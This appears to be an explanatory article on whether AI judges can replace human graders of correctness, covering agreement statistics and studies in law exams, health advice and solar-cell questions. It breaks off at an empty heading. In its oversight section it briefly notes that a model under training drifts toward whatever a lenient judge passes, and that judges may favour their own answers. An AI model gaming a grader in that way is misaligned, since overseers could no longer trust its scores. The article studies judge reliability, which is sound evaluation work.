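# Can AI judges replace human evaluators in grading correctness?

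## What an AI judge does, and what replacing a human would mean

An AI judge is a language model that grades a language model's answers. The practice, known as "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), spread because human grading is slow and expensive. Developers use such judges to rank models, to supply the reward signal in training, and to pick the best of several draft answers (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *JudgeBench*).

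AI judges also grade style, tone and safety. Correctness is harder to delegate to them because a fluent wrong answer can look much like a right one, and AI judges are themselves the kind of system that produces fluent wrong answers.

### From question to verdict

Someone asks the model being tested (the candidate) a question and stores its answer. A program then puts the question and answer into a prompt with grading instructions and sends it to the judge. The judge generates text, and the program extracts a verdict from it. The verdict may be a 1 or a 0, a score out of ten, or a letter for the better of two answers. In this basic form, the judge doesn't look anything up or run code.

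The meaning of an AI judge's verdict depends on its instructions, which often cover more than correctness. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) built a test from Korean fire-safety regulations and told its judge to return 1 if an answer was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to an official answer, and 0 otherwise. A 0 can therefore mean that the answer is false, or that it is true but not comprehensive enough. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the practice, used broader criteria. Its default prompt asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then give a single number or letter.

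An AI judge can grade a single answer ("pointwise" grading) or choose between two ("pairwise" grading). Pointwise grading gives each answer its own verdict, which is what a teacher marking homework needs. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), for instance, the judge scores one student's solution against a marking scheme and has to decide on partial credit. Pairwise grading is better at picking up small differences, but Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. A pairwise verdict also doesn't establish correctness, since the winner can still be wrong if the loser is worse, and the verdict can change with the order in which the answers are shown. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases, so they ran every comparison twice and counted a reversal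 as a tie.

What else the judge is given matters at least as much. If it gets a reference answer, one that somebody holds to be correct, it mostly has to compare the submitted answer with it. If it gets evidence, such as the relevant statute, it has to read the evidence and apply it. If it gets neither, which is called reference-free grading, it must in effect recall or work out the answer itself, and a judge that cannot solve the problem has little to go on except how the submitted answer looks.

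Being able to solve the problem does not guarantee a sound verdict either. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a customer who buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One candidate answered $115 and the other $295. Asked to solve the problem by itself, GPT-4 got $280. Asked to judge, it wrote out the three correct subtotals, added them up to $295 and pronounced that answer right. Over ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Instructions to solve the problem first brought this down to 6. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and then saw its own solution as the reference answer, 3 failures remained. That is a tiny experiment on a 2023 model, but it separates the set-ups nicely: same judge, same questions, and a failure rate of anywhere from 15% to 70% depending on what stood in the prompt.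 (A reference answer produced this way can of course be wrong, and some of the reference answers in MT-Bench were.)

### Where the practice came from, and what it first measured

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions covering writing, maths, coding and other everyday uses of a chatbot. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers they preferred, gathering about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 then voted on the same pairs. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. Much of the later confidence in AI judges is based on this result, often quoted as "over 80% agreement".

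Excluding ties also excludes the cases in which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, leaving only 859 of 1,343 votes. When all votes were counted, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random voting. Agreement also depended on how different the two models were, rising from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

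Newer judges do about as well on this kind of task. In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two human evaluators chose between two answers to each of 120 health queries. The preferences implied by Claude Opus 5.5's scores matched theirs on 90% of queries, and those implied by GPT-6 Sol's scores matched on 78 to 80%. The two evaluators agreed with each other on 110 of the 120 queries (about 92%).

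These figures all measure preference, though, and reading them as measures of correctness requires assuming that people prefer the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues did not claim this. They note that their study combines several dimensions, including accuracy, into a single measure of helpfulness. The assumption came later, partly through the way researchers used the word "accuracy". *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) follows a common convention by defining a judge's "accuracy" as the share of pairs in which it picks the output that human annotators preferred.

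Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined how closely people's preferences track the truth in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers for overall quality and another to mark specific errors in them. Refusals to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it far less. The researchers then had models write in a more or less assertive tone, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers had missed factual errors whatever the tone, but missed more when it was confident.

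Citations seem to work in a similar way, at least for some audiences. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses users' votes between models that search the web. Citations that supported their claims raised an answer's appeal (a weight of 0.29 in the statistical model of the votes), and irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27). By contrast, *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, found that its users clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. The gap between what voters prefer and what is correct therefore depends on who is voting and on what.

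The gap probably widens as questions get harder. Tan and colleagues argue that a good grader should check first whether an answer addresses the question, then whether it is true, and only then how well it reads. They argue that crowdworkers who are short of time tend to judge by how well the answer reads when the question is a hard proof or a piece of code. An AI judge validated on their votes would score well by doing the same. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats the general problem as one of measurement, arguing that high agreement with human verdicts means nothing if those verdicts are not valid.

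### Four measures on one table

The way out is to compare the judge with something better than a preference. Chae and colleagues took real questions that people had sent to the Korean fire agency, along with the agency's official replies. GPT-4o answered the questions, and GPT-4o, as judge, graded the answers against the official replies. Two of the researchers then graded the same answers by hand, with both the official reply and the relevant legal documents in front of them. The results, as shares of all answers:

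| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The *agreement rate* is the share of answers on which the two verdicts coincide: 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3%.

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Out of every 100 answers, humans found 72.0 correct and the judge passed 61.2 of those, so its sensitivity is 85%. It rejected 27.1 of the 28.0 wrong answers, so its specificity is 97%. Nearly all of the judge's errors were therefore correct answers that it failed, which the agreement rate alone doesn't show. The judge was strict, and often failed answers that went into more detail than a terse official reply.

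*Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance. Two graders who pass most answers will often agree even if neither reads them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula as κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader says "correct". Here the humans passed 72.0% and the judge 62.1%, so Pₑ is 0.720 × 0.621 + 0.280 × 0.379 ≈ 0.553, and kappa is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.74. On the usual verbal scale, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial". The two human raters had a kappa of 0.88 with each other.

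The sensitivity and specificity above are relative to two human raters, so they measure correctness only to the extent that those raters were right. That seems a reasonable assumption when raters have an official answer to consult, but a weaker one when they don't. The word "accuracy" can also hide this dependence on reference labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) is unusually explicit that its accuracy figures mean agreement with the labels supplied with each test. A blind human re-check of disputed items favoured one of its two judges, GPT-6 Astra, by up to 3.3 points more than those labels did.

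A high agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are right, and the judge passes all 100 without reading them. Its agreement rate is 90%, higher than the fire-safety judge's, and its sensitivity is 100%. But its specificity is 0, because it passed all ten wrong answers. Its kappa is also 0, because a grader who always says "correct" would agree with the truth 90% of the time by chance. As candidates improve and wrong answers become rarer, this judge's agreement rate rises, even though it still catches no errors.

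Real choices between judges can go wrong in the same way. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that checked 1,000 responses, 83 of which were safety violations. The first judge had an overall accuracy of 90% but missed 36 violations. The second missed 20, but its accuracy was 85% because it raised more false alarms. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick the first judge, even though it missed nearly twice as many violations.

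Kappa catches the empty judge, and it can separate judges that agreement puts side by side. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of human experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. It has a flaw of its own, however. Collot and colleagues warn that it sinks towards zero when one kind of answer is rare, even if the judge is good. Take the fire-safety judge with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, and give it a candidate that is right 95% of the time: kappa drops from 0.74 to 0.35. For this reason Collot and colleagues recommend the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not move when the mix of answers does. (For the empty judge it is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.)

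Many papers instead report the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, which is even weaker evidence. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with the human scores could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45.

### Three things "replace" can mean

**In the literal sense, replacing a human grader means giving the same verdict on each item.** Han and colleagues test this by putting the judge in a group with three human graders and checking whether its agreement with the others differs noticeably from theirs. This sense matters when each verdict has its own consequences, as a student's mark does. Since human graders disagree among themselves, the natural standard is that the judge agrees with a person about as well as a second person would. Comparisons with human raters are direct evidence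 of whether a judge meets this standard. A judge that does has reproduced the human verdicts, including any mistakes in them.

Replacing a human evaluator can mean producing the same overall score or the same ranking of models. Someone choosing between two systems needs only the totals, and errors in individual verdicts may cancel out. In the health-checkup study, the AI judges disagreed with the human evaluators on 10 to 27% of queries, yet they preferred one of the two systems in 65 to 72% of cases, compared with 67 and 68% for the evaluators. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three AI judges ranked three experimental settings in the same order as three human annotators did, although their scores for individual cases did not follow the human scores.

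A judge can also agree with human raters on most items and still get the total wrong. The fire-safety judge did this, since it would report that the candidate is right 62.1% of the time where the humans found 72.0%. For a ranking, a uniformly strict judge may be harmless, because it shrinks the gaps between candidates without changing their order. By the arithmetic of Collot and colleagues, a true difference of ten points would show up as about eight with this judge. The order is preserved only if the judge is equally strict with every candidate, and a judge that is more lenient with its own answers, or with those of similar models, would not meet that condition.

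Replacing a human can mean providing a check good enough for oversight, where the purpose is to catch and correct a model's errors in testing or training. The judge needs high specificity, meaning that it rejects a large share of wrong answers, on errors that are hard to see, because a model under training will drift towards whatever the judge lets through. An average over easy items is little evidence of this. Agreement with people is not sufficient evidence either, because if both the human grader and the judge miss a subtle flaw, both pass the answer and the agreement rate goes up.

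The hardest case is a judge that checks a model stronger than itself. Tan and colleagues built their test on the premise that a model that cannot reliably answer a question correctly will also struggle to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones. The 2024 results fit that premise. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing when choosing between a correct and a subtly incorrect answer to hard questions. Judges have improved a great deal since then, but so have the models they grade, and oversight depends on the gap between them. A reference answer closes that gap, because comparing an answer with a reference is easier than solving the problem. But no reference answer exists for a problem that no person or weaker model has solved.

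## Studies that compare AI judges with human raters

In most studies of AI judges, researchers collect answers, ask two or more people to grade each one, and have the AI judge grade the same answers. They then measure how well the AI agrees with the people and how well the people agree with each other. The agreement between people is the standard for assessing the AI, so the 85% agreement that was a good result on MT-Bench would be a poor one on questions where people agree 98% of the time.

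### Marking against a reference answer

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on trivia questions because people rarely disagree about how to grade the answers. Nine models answered 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with lists of accepted answers. Eleven language models and two simple string-matching programs then marked the answers right or wrong using those lists. On a sample of the answers, individual people matched the majority verdict of three human graders 98.5% of the time, so human disagreement could explain very little of a judge's error.

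Nearly every judge had high percent agreement with human raters, but Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, differed more between judges. Llama-3 8B agreed with people on more than 80% of answers but had a pi of only 0.59. The best judge, Llama-3 70B, had a pi of 0.88, compared with 0.96 for humans.

Thakur and colleagues also found that judges with more than 90% agreement could give a candidate a score more than ten points away from the human one. Even the judges with a pi above 0.80 were up to five points off. As with the fire-safety judge, errors distort the total when most of them are in the same direction. A judge that disagrees with people about 10% of a candidate's answers can be at most ten points off for that candidate, so the larger gaps presumably arise because the agreement figure is an average across candidates, while the score is for a single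 candidate.

A judge can also agree poorly with human graders and still rank models almost perfectly. One of the string-matching programs passed any answer that contained an accepted string. Its pi was 0.64, yet it put the nine models in almost the same order as the human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, as good as GPT-4 Turbo's. It made crude mistakes, but about equally often for every model. The judges in this study are now out of date, but any judge can still do well on one of agreement, scores and rankings and badly on another.

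Han and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 54 language models judging 1,994 answers to questions from six sources, including technical support and corporate documents. Human graders had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot to take part, and three of them scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. Each AI judge scored every answer twice, once with the reference answer first and once with the submitted answer first, and its final score was the average of the two.

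Han and colleagues first filtered the 54 AI judges by correlation, and 36 reached the required 0.80 with the average human score. Correlation doesn't detect a judge that is always too harsh, so they then measured agreement using kappa. The human graders had an average kappa of 0.80 with each other. For each AI judge, the researchers calculated z = (κ_judge − κ_human) / σ_human, where σ_human is the spread of kappa among the pairs of human graders, and they called a judge "human-like" if z lay between −1 and 1. Of the 36 judges, 23 qualified, four agreed with the human graders noticeably more than the human graders agreed with each other, and nine agreed noticeably less.

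This is good evidence that many models can replace a person on individual verdicts when they are given the right answer. The exact number of models is less meaningful, because three graders form only three pairs, so σ_human is calculated from three numbers, and raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 1.96 increases the total from 18 judges to 33. The top-ranked judge, Mixtral-8x22B, had also written some of the answers it graded.

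### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test that compares an AI judge with human raters and gives a yes or no on whether to use the judge, which a kappa of 0.7 doesn't. The test needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. For example, three people could each mark the same 100 answers as correct or incorrect.

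1. Leave Ana out. Ben's and Carl's verdicts now serve as the standard.
2. For each answer, work out what share of the remaining raters gave the same verdict as the AI, and what share gave the same verdict as Ana. If Ben and Carl both said "correct", the AI said "correct" and Ana said "incorrect", the AI gets 1 and Ana gets 0.
3. Count how often each did at least as well as the other, with ties counting for both. Say that the AI did at least as well as Ana on 90 answers, and Ana did at least as well as the AI on 94.
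4. Allow for cost. An AI verdict is far cheaper than a human one, so the researcher subtracts an allowance, ε, from the human's figure. With ε = 0.15, Ana's 0.94 drops to 0.79, below the AI's 0.90. A t-test then checks whether luck could explain the result. The average difference is 0.04 in Ana's favour with a standard deviation of about 0.40, so t = (0.04 − 0.15) / (0.40 / √100) = −2.75, which is very unlikely to be luck. The AI beats Ana.
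5. Do the same for Ben and for Carl, with a correction for running several tests at once, and count the wins. The AI passes if it beats at least half of the raters, which here means two of the three.

Ana was slightly better than the AI in this example but still lost. Passing therefore means that the AI is not much worse than the people it would replace, considering what they cost. Calderon and colleagues recommend a larger allowance for experts (0.2) than for skilled non-experts (0.15). A larger allowance makes the test easier to pass, so an AI judge awkwardly gets the most leeway when it replaces the most qualified people.

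Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tried up to 24 combinations on each dataset, and the correction in the last step covers only the number of human raters.

A follow-up, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), reports less favourable results for newer models. It adapts the idea to datasets in which different people grade different items. The test draws three human verdicts per item, replaces one at random with the AI's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls by more than a set margin. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the AI passed in 71 of 201 pairings, or in 95 if each model used the prompt that suited it best. The outcome depended mainly on the task. Every judge passed on one dataset, and none passed on four others.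 On one of those four, human agreement was almost perfect (0.90), and replacing one human verdict with even the best AI judge's lowered it to 0.61. Many of the tasks concern irony, abuse or preference, so the pass rate is at most a rough guide to how well AI judges grade correctness.

### Law exams, where examiners disagree

Legal essays are much harder to grade than trivia answers, for people as well as AI judges. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 German law exams on the usual scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average.

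Nagl and colleagues focus on this problem. Their main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a reference solution and a ten-part marking scheme. They validated it on 45 solutions to 15 cases. A third of the solutions were written by people alone, a third by people working with AI, and a third by a model. Three reviewers marked each solution without knowing its source, and the expert who had devised the case also marked it.

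The judge's mark was typically 10.8 points (out of 100) from the average of the three blind reviewers. The reviewers' highest and lowest marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the gap between the highest and lowest of three marks is naturally larger than the distance of one mark from an average. If the marks scatter roughly normally, a fourth human reviewer would land about 13 points from the average of the other three. By that estimate, the judge was about as close as a person would be, or slightly closer. It was neither harsh nor lenient overall, since its average mark differed from the reviewers' by only 0.01 points.

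The alternative annotator test gave a more mixed result. On the human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five blind reviewers and passed, while four other AI judges beat two or fewer. Nagl and colleagues then used the case author's mark as the standard and checked whether the AI or a blind reviewer came closer to it. GPT-5.4-mini again beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but it beat none on model-written solutions.

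This drop matters because AI judges mostly grade model-written answers, so a validation on human work may not carry over. However, the evidence is thin. Each reviewer had marked only 7 to 21 of the relevant solutions, when the recommended number is 50 to 100. The 95% interval for the share of reviewers that GPT-5.4-mini beats on human-written work runs from 0.15 to 0.95. A judge also fails this test by default when there is too little data, so beating no reviewers doesn't prove that the judge was worse than them. Still, two other findings suggest that the drop is real. The winning rate fell for all six AI judges, and GPT-5.4-mini's correlation with the human marks was lower for model-written solutions (0.64) than for human-written ones (0.76).

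*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows where such disagreement can come from. Three qualified examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 essays from the Thai bar exam, and all of them were given the question, a reference answer and the official grading rules. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but for any number of graders. On two of the three questions, alpha was 0.75 both among the examiners and among the three main AI judges. On the remaining question, it was 0.68 among the AI judges and −0.34 among the examiners, which is worse than chance.

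The trouble came from three essays that reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that justifies it. Under the grading rules, a right conclusion earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if the reasoning is good. No rule covers a missing citation. The marks, out of ten, were:

| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
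|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Essay 1** | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| **Essay 2** | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| **Essay 3** | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

All three AI judges identified the missing section each time. Their marks for the first essay were close to the examiners' average of 5.3, which no examiner gave. This would count as a success in a study that compared AI marks with the human average, even though the examiners disagreed about whether the candidate should get almost no marks or most of them, and the AI marks matched neither view.

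Akarajaradwong and colleagues found similar leniency in the wider panel of 26 AI judges. On these essays, 22 of them averaged 5 or more, which the researchers count as agreeing with the two lenient examiners. Only one scored close to the strict examiner, and it did so inconsistently. The researchers argue that the usual way of choosing a judge causes this, because choosing the model that agrees best with a human panel means choosing one that follows the majority. That seems right, but the whole effect depends on three essays and one examiner. It is also unclear what the correct mark would be. Until the exam board decides how many marks to deduct for a missing citation, an AI judge's disagreement with an examiner can't be counted as an error.

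### Health advice in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested AI judges that had no reference answer. Rwandan community health workers had submitted questions of the kind they would ask a clinician, and five models and local clinicians had answered them. Six Rwandan doctors, working in two teams, scored 524 question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, missing information, possible harm and fit with local conditions. Two doctors scored each answer separately, then met to discuss any difference of more than one point. Five AI judges received the same criteria and four examples of human scoring.

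The researchers called a judge equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs, with 95% probability. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. GPT-5 was harsher than the doctors on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight.

Since some judges were too harsh and others too lenient, Williams and colleagues also combined them into "juries". The best jury reached equivalence on five criteria. Even this result is probably optimistic, because they chose the jury's weights to fit the same human scores they then compared it with.

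The AI judges agreed with each other more than the doctors did, with an average kappa of 0.53 between two AI judges and 0.32 between two doctors. The average between an AI judge and a doctor was only 0.22, so several AI judges giving the same verdict is weak evidence that a doctor would give it too. The doctors found some answers demographically biased, but virtually every AI judge gave every answer a perfect score on that criterion. Four of the five AI judges also performed worse when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

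OpenAI got a much more favourable result with HealthBench, its own test of medical answers. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-4.1 matched expert human graders on all 34 criteria examined. But the judge's task was very different from the one in the Rwandan study, where it had to decide for itself whether an answer agreed with medical consensus. For each HealthBench case, clinicians had written specific criteria, such as whether the answer states which medication to take and at what dose, and the judge only had to decide whether the answer met each one. Like a reference answer, detailed criteria mean that an expert has already done the hardest part of the grading. GPT-4.1's result shows that an AI can apply a doctor's criteria, which is a narrower job than the Rwandan doctors had.

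*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini came close to human evaluators when it scored clinical summaries with an established instrument. Its intraclass correlation (a measure of how consistently graders score the same items) was 0.82. The same explanation may apply here, because a judge that sees the source text can check a summary against it without knowing much medicine.

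The main argument for accepting an imperfect AI judge is its lower cost. The Rwandan doctors received about $9.17 per answer, while Claude, the most expensive of the AI judges, cost about 12 cents, some 75 times less. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* estimates that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, human review of the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the doctors' fee. Claude could check the same number for roughly $1.8 million. At that scale, the realistic alternative to an AI judge is often to have humans check a small sample, or to check nothing. Williams and colleagues still consider it too early to phase out human experts, although they think AI juries might be good enough to screen out grossly unsuitable models.

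### When the raters set the standard

All of these comparisons use people as the standard, so they can't detect an error that the people and the AI share. Calderon and colleagues assume that nobody has the true labels, so they compare the AI judge with each rater in turn, using the other raters' labels as the standard. This works well if the raters' mistakes are unrelated. But if Ana, Ben and Carl all believe the same wrong thing about a drug dose, the test favours an AI judge that makes the same mistake over one that uses the correct dose. On every answer that depends on the dose, the first judge ties with each rater and the second loses to each of them.

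How much this matters depends on how often the raters are right. Omar and colleagues checked this on one set of images with known labels, which people identified correctly 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Agreement is thus a good substitute for accuracy when people are nearly always right, but they probably aren't when judging a long proof or a difficult diagnosis. In simulations where the AI shared a bias with the people, worse judges still passed less than 5% of the time, but Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias limits every test based on human labels.

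Human disagreement causes a different problem by making the test easier to pass. If Ana, Ben and Carl grade by tossing coins, an AI judge that also tosses a coin will match Ben and Carl about as often as Ana does. With enough items, the allowance for cost then lets the AI pass. In Omar and colleagues' version of the test, the permitted loss of agreement is a tenth of the human disagreement, so it is 0.01 when human agreement is 0.9 and 0.08 when human agreement is 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

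An AI judge that passes in German law has therefore met a much looser standard than one that passes on trivia, where people almost never disagree. Failures can also be hard to interpret. Williams and colleagues point out that when an AI judge disagreed with the Rwandan doctors, the judge may have been closer to the truth. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no independent definition of a correct answer.

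## Tests in which the right answer is known

When an AI judge and a doctor disagree, researchers can tell which is right only if they have the correct answer from another source. They can get one for some questions, such as maths problems and statistics that a program can compute. On these questions, a study can count the judge's errors as well as its disagreements with people.

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench (2024) from existing datasets of questions with known answers. It has 350 pairs of answers on general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. GPT-4o often did barely better than guessing. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents*, a 2025 review, reports that reward models, which developers train to score answers as people would, picked the correct answer 59 to 64% of the time. Judges score much lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench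 because the pairs are harder and the labels show which answer is correct instead of which one people preferred.

### Questions the judge could and could not answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, looked at which questions an AI judge gets wrong. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full worked answers, spending about an hour on each. One is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts for the first nine months. The correct expense is $7,875, but an answer that gave $3,000, the amount the company has paid so far, would read just as well.

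The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4 had written the reference answers, and the researchers rewrote the 15 that were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. For the finance questions, the graders were the same professionals. All the graders could see the reference answer and consult any source except a chatbot, and they marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. All three graders gave the same clear verdict on only 54% of the answers. The researchers dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no verdict, which probably made the AI judges' task easier.

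Five of the six models then graded the answers. Since they had also taken the test, the researchers knew which questions each judge could answer. These are the results for GPT-4o grading one answer at a time, given as Cohen's kappa with the human graders:

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly** | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
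| **Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly** | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's verdicts on the questions it had failed were close to worthless. Its kappa was 0.16 with a margin of error of 0.14, so the true figure could be near zero. The other four judges had kappas between 0.03 and 0.18 on the questions they had failed, and a human-written reference raised these to between 0.56 and 0.69.

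Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, and hard questions get more wrong ones, so differences between the two rows may partly reflect that mix. This may be why GPT-4o seems to grade better with a human reference on the questions it had failed. Within a row, the answers and the human verdicts stay the same and only the prompt changes, so the rise from 0.16 to 0.81 is an effect of the reference.

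A judge's average accuracy over all the questions hides the problem. GPT-4o had answered about 70% of the questions correctly, so its average mostly reflects questions it could answer. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 95% of answers when it can solve the question and on 60% when it can't. On a test where it can solve nine questions in ten, it will be right 91.5% of the time. A developer who sees that figure and then uses the judge on a harder test, where it can solve three in ten, will get only 70.5% accuracy. Wrong answers also tend to be on the hard questions, so the judge is least reliable where errors are most common.

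Letting the judge write its own reference doesn't fix this. A correct reference helps a little, but the judge can only write one if it can solve the question. Otherwise its reference is wrong, so it fails correct answers and passes any that contain the same mistake. When GPT-4o chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to questions it had failed, using its own answer as the reference lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. The method worked for GPT-4 on the bookshop problem because GPT-4 could do the sum.

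Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges did worse with a plausible but wrong reference answer than with none. To create the wrong references, people edited good ones to reach a false result while keeping their style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had a kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question and 0.21 with an edited one.

People don't have to write the answer key themselves, however. On the same questions, reference answers written by GPT-4o and checked by people gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written ones, and the margins of error overlap. Once checked, a reference answer can be used to grade every new model, whereas human graders have to read each new answer. Here 200 references were enough to grade 1,200 answers, and they could be used again for the next 1,200 answers to the same questions.

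### A much stronger judge on solar cells

GPT-4o is an old model, and a better one would fail fewer of these questions. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, which have a large research literature. A typical question asks for the median efficiency of a group of devices, or how many papers report a certain result. A program computed the correct answers from a database of 45,441 device records, so the ground truth didn't depend on anyone's judgement of the answers.

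Six systems answered every question using the same small language model, Qwen3-14B. They differed in how they retrieved information, and one retrieved none. Of the 4,530 answers, 20.4% were correct. Each judge graded every answer under three conditions: with the computed answer, with the material the system had retrieved, and with neither.

| Judge | What it saw | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa | Share it passed (truth: 20.4%) |
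|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | Computed answer | 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.98 | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved material | 66.8% | 91.1% | 0.58 | 20.8% |
| | Neither | 69.3% | 88.9% | 0.56 | 23.0% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | Computed answer | 83.4% | 89.7% | 0.67 | 25.2% |
| | Retrieved material | 59.1% | 69.9% | 0.23 | 36.0% |
| | Neither | 58.9% | 54.3% | 0.09 | 48.4% |

Opus 5.5 graded nearly perfectly when it was given the computed answer, but was mediocre without it. Showing it the passages the system had retrieved barely helped, because there were at most eight and many of the questions cover dozens or hundreds of papers. On questions that compare two materials or ask about a trend over time, its kappa was at most 0.09 without the computed answer, which is about chance, and at least 0.90 with it.

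An AI judge can get the total nearly right while grading many individual answers wrongly. In the second row of the table, Opus 5.5 passed 20.8% of the answers when 20.4% were correct, but out of every 100 answers it failed about seven that were right and passed about seven that were wrong. The two kinds of error cancelled out here, but they don't always. One of the six systems could query the database directly, and 52.6% of its answers were correct. Given only the question and the answer, Opus 5.5 passed 66.4% of them.

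The smaller judges got the ranking wrong as well. Without the computed answers, Qwen3-14B and the even smaller Qwen3-8B both gave first place to the system that looked nothing up, which was right 4.2% of the time and was the worst of the six. Qwen3-8B passed 91.3% of its wrong answers. (Qwen3-14B was also grading its own writing, which may have made it more lenient.)

Some of the gap between the conditions has little to do with knowledge. The computed answer came with a rule about how close an answer had to be. A judge without the computed answer lacked that rule and also had to guess what the question covered, such as whether cells that stack two materials counted towards a record, so some of Opus 5.5's errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. The results apply to a judge that only reads and has no access to the database. If the judge had been able to run its own queries,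 it might have worked out many of the answers.

### Too generous, or too strict?

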